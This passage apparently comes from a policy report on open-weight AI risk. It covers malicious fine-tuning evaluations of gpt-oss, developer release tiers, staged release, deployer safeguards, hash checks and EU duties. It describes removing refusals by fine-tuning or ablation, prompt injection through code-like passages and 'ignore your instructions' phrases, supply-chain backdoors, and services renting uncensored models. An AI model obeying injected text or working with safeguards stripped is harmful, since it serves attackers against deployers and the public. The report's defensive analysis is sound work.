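One of the biology tests shows why the fine-tuning was necessary. It requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the experts. Testing only the release version would have missed that ability.

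Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early or mishandling tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

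OpenAI decided to release the model, partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues judged that its marginal risk was small, meaning that it added little to what attackers could already do with other models. They had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But their harness was simple and their training data limited, so a real attacker might make the model more harmful than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement makes the assessment somewhat more credible.

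The study also tested OpenAI's attempt to limit what gpt-oss knew by cutting several biology datasets by about half before training. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut. This may have worked less well than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* because halving the data still leaves many documents to learn from.

Developers that consider only marginal risk can approve a series of releases that are dangerous together. Suppose every developer accepts a model that scores up to three points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten successive releases that each add two points would all pass, and together they would raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also judging each model's absolute risk.

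We can infer little about current models from the 2025 result. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, published last month.

### What later developers have tested

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release whose developer had reported this kind of test. Some developers have since described other checks, but these don't cover everything an attacker could do. Mistral says that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, the highest rate of any open-weight model. That figure is for the published version, and an operator can remove its refusals.

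A policy DeepSeek published on 3 December comes closer. It requires DeepSeek to test, without its server safeguards, every model it plans to release openly, because those safeguards don't come with the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The tests cover hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Removing the server's filters still leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so DeepSeek would also need to fine-tune or ablate the model to learn what an attacker could get from it.

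The policy sorts models into three tiers in each risk area, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* also describes:

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's limits for unacceptable risk, strict precautions and a committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
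| L3 | At or above the global frontier | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and those limits, and the committee's approval |

The lowest tier has the weakness Wallace and colleagues warned about, because whenever another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish more capable models of its own under the lightest conditions. Most committee members are from DeepSeek, though the committee can invite outside experts.

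Other Chinese developers have limited what they publish. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. If a developer reduces an ability by leaving material out of training, the reduction should last longer than a refusal. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that no current method can eliminate a model's risk.

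### Releasing a model in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by first giving people access to the model in other ways. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August. Approved security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's account of its own release. Z.AI also used the delay to warn organisations about flaws in their systems, giving them a chance to fix the flaws before attackers could download the model.

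Each stage provides different evidence. API use shows how people misuse the model with the hosted safeguards on, but not what the model would do after somebody altered its weights, so at least one group of testers needs full access to the weights. Staging protects people only if the developer is willing to stop when the tests go badly.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers. It can still publish a safer version, but operators have to choose to install it. Because the release can't be undone, a developer that isn't sure about it can start with a closed service and publish the weights later.

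### Taking on an open-weight agent

A company that hosts an open-weight model itself takes over most of a provider's safety work. Mistral warns that the guardrails on its API don't automatically come with the downloaded weights. The hosting company first has to find out which safeguards did come with them.

The deployer should test the model's refusals and its resistance to prompt injection on the exact copy, harness and tools it will use. A developer's published average is a poor substitute. Mistral's 96.6% average refusal rate for Large 4 comes from three tests, and only AgentHarm gives the model tools and harmful tasks to carry out. If the tests count equally, Large 4 could have refused as few as 89.8% of AgentHarm's tasks while refusing everything in the other two.

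Prompt injection needs particular attention because open-weight models did much worse than the leading closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter says attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions. A company's tests should include such passages as well as the familiar "ignore your instructions" attacks.

The company then has to replace the hosted safeguards it still needs:

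| What a closed model's provider may do | What the deploying company needs instead |
|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | A filter on its own server that users can't bypass |
| Check tool results for hidden instructions | A filter that reads tool results before the model does |
| Trace misuse to an account | A separate login for each user, and logs that somebody reads |
| Suspend an abusive user | A person with the authority and the means to revoke access |
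| Repair flaws in the model | Someone who follows new releases, tests them and installs them |

The most important of these safeguards depends on who uses the agent. A shop that offers an agent to the public needs filters against misuse and a way to block users. A company whose own engineers use a coding agent can usually start by limiting the agent's access to files, the network and credentials, since those limits also contain the damage when the model follows a hidden instruction. A company drawn to an open-weight model by savings like Revolut's should include the cost of these safeguards in the model's price.

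### Checking that a copy is unaltered

Anyone can alter an open-weight model and upload the altered copy under a similar name. To avoid such copies, a company should download the model from the developer's own account and record the exact version.

The company can then compute a hash of each file and compare it with the hash the developer published. If even one weight differs, the hashes won't match. It should get the developer's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who replaced a file there could have replaced its hash too. It should check every file in the package, since the files that come with the weights can contain code, or a template that adds instructions to each prompt.

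Comparing hashes doesn't work directly on compressed copies, which many operators use because they need less memory. Compression changes the numbers in the weights, so a compressed copy's hash never matches the original's. The company can verify the original and compress it itself, or use a compressed version from the developer that has its own hash. Comparing how a stranger's copy and the developer's hosted service respond to requests gives weaker evidence, because if only the hosted service refuses, the refusal may have come from a filter on the developer's servers.

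A matching hash proves that the company has the file the developer published, but that file may itself contain a flaw. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several organisations, any of which could add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a company still needs to limit what the agent can reach. After installation, the company should store the weights where neither the agent nor ordinary users can change them, and repeat the hash check whenever the model starts.

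Researchers are developing ways to trace a model whose history is unknown, either by inferring which original it came from or by looking for a watermark that the developer placed in the weights. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, so a company shouldn't rely on them when it could download a verified original.

### What can still stop a malicious operator

An operator can remove every safeguard inside an agent built on an open-weight model by altering the model and editing the harness. After that, only people and systems outside the agent can restrict what it does.

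Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove altered models or ask people to identify themselves before downloading one. These measures would mostly affect people who can't alter a model themselves and depend on someone else's altered copy. They wouldn't stop a skilled team, which can alter the original, or anyone who already has a copy. Such platforms already host thousands of altered models, and Tse and colleagues point out that the original's restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered versions.

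Computing providers have some influence because the largest models don't fit on an ordinary computer. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and needs eight Nvidia H200 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, renting them costs about $24 an hour. A criminal can afford that, but the rental company has a record of the customer and can close the account if somebody reports an attack. However, the company may not see what the model is doing, and smaller models run on hardware the criminal can own.

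Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has restricted certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some existing suppliers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. The rule may therefore slow the next open-weight models, but it doesn't affect those that people have already downloaded. It will affect developers unevenly, since Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

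Some businesses now rent out altered models, so their customers need neither technical skill nor the hardware. Abliteration.ai offers modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a website and an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company says it wants to help defenders, who need to reproduce attacks that ordinary models refuse to carry out. Customers can add their own guardrails through a moderation layer, but a malicious customer has no reason to do so. The company also lacks robust identity checks. But unlike a model on a private computer, such a service has an owner who can monitor requests, exclude customers and be held accountable in court.

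The services an agent needs to carry out an attack can run their own checks, whatever model the attacker uses. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, an email company can block bulk messages, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can screen each order for dangerous sequences. These checks work only for harm that passes through the service. An operator who wants written advice or malicious code doesn't need these services, and one who finds a supplier without checks can avoid the suppliers that have them.

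Better defences can also make the agent's abilities less useful to attackers. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, defenders with access to those closed models have about that long to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can find them. This advantage shrinks as the lag does, and it disappears if organisations are slow to install the fixes. Defenders also need models that don't refuse to help find and fix flaws.

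The law mainly restrains people the authorities can identify and reach. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes despite such a clause. Laws aimed at developers have more effect, because developers are few and have businesses to protect. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson link the recent cuts in Chinese models' hacking abilities to this proposal.

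Among these measures, checks by outside services and repairs to vulnerable systems look the most dependable, because they don't require anyone to find the operator or control the copies. But they take the longest to put in place, and each covers only part of the possible harm.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The companies acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also said that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban around this time and decided against it.

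Anthropic didn't sign. A few days later, CBS News reports, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in a post that open weights help people develop safeguards. He thought they were at least as likely to make that harder. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells processors to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The evidence supports the letter's argument about defence. Hugging Face was able to use an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers when closed models refused. The letter's argument about safeguards is harder to settle. Openness helps people find problems, since researchers needed access to weights to discover that refusal ablation gets past defences such as SEAM. But it hasn't yet produced a safeguard that reliably withstands a hostile operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers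 may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an open release may also make some closed models less safe.

Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because developers elsewhere will otherwise supply most of the world's open-weight models. Honest companies would benefit from an open model that resists prompt injection as well as the best closed models do. A malicious operator could still choose the least protected model available, so this policy would help honest companies much more than it would help victims of deliberate misuse.

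Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model by its demonstrated safety, instead of treating release as all or nothing. The framework from Tse and colleagues similarly sorts models into three zones. Developers fully release models in the green zone, restrict or stage release in the yellow zone, and suspend release in the red zone. To place a model, a developer considers where people might run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model can therefore move from red to yellow if, for example, more DNA suppliers start checking orders.

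Under this framework, a given ability counts as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer can't rely on filters or account bans. That is sensible, but developers assign models to zones by overall judgement, with no fixed formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek includes loss of control among its four main risks.

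### What EU law asks of developers and modifiers

The EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, open or closed. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. For open-weight models that pose systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), Tse and colleagues list four duties under the Code: evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. Özcan and colleagues say the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor a model once its weights are public. It encourages open-weight developers to focus on building in safeguards before release, providing clear documentation, and telling users about the risks.

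Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes a model to read receipts is unlikely to become its provider, and one that only edits the harness hasn't modified the model. Removing refusals is a less obvious case, because it adds little to what the model can do but might significantly increase the systemic risk of a very capable model. A company should check the European Commission's guidelines on which modifications count before it makes such a change.

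It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone alters a published model and uses it to cause harm. The developer no longer controls the copy, the person who altered it may be anonymous, and the platform that hosted it may never have examined it. A company that deploys an open-weight agent can at least clarify its own role by recording which version it installed, what it changed and which tests the agent passed.
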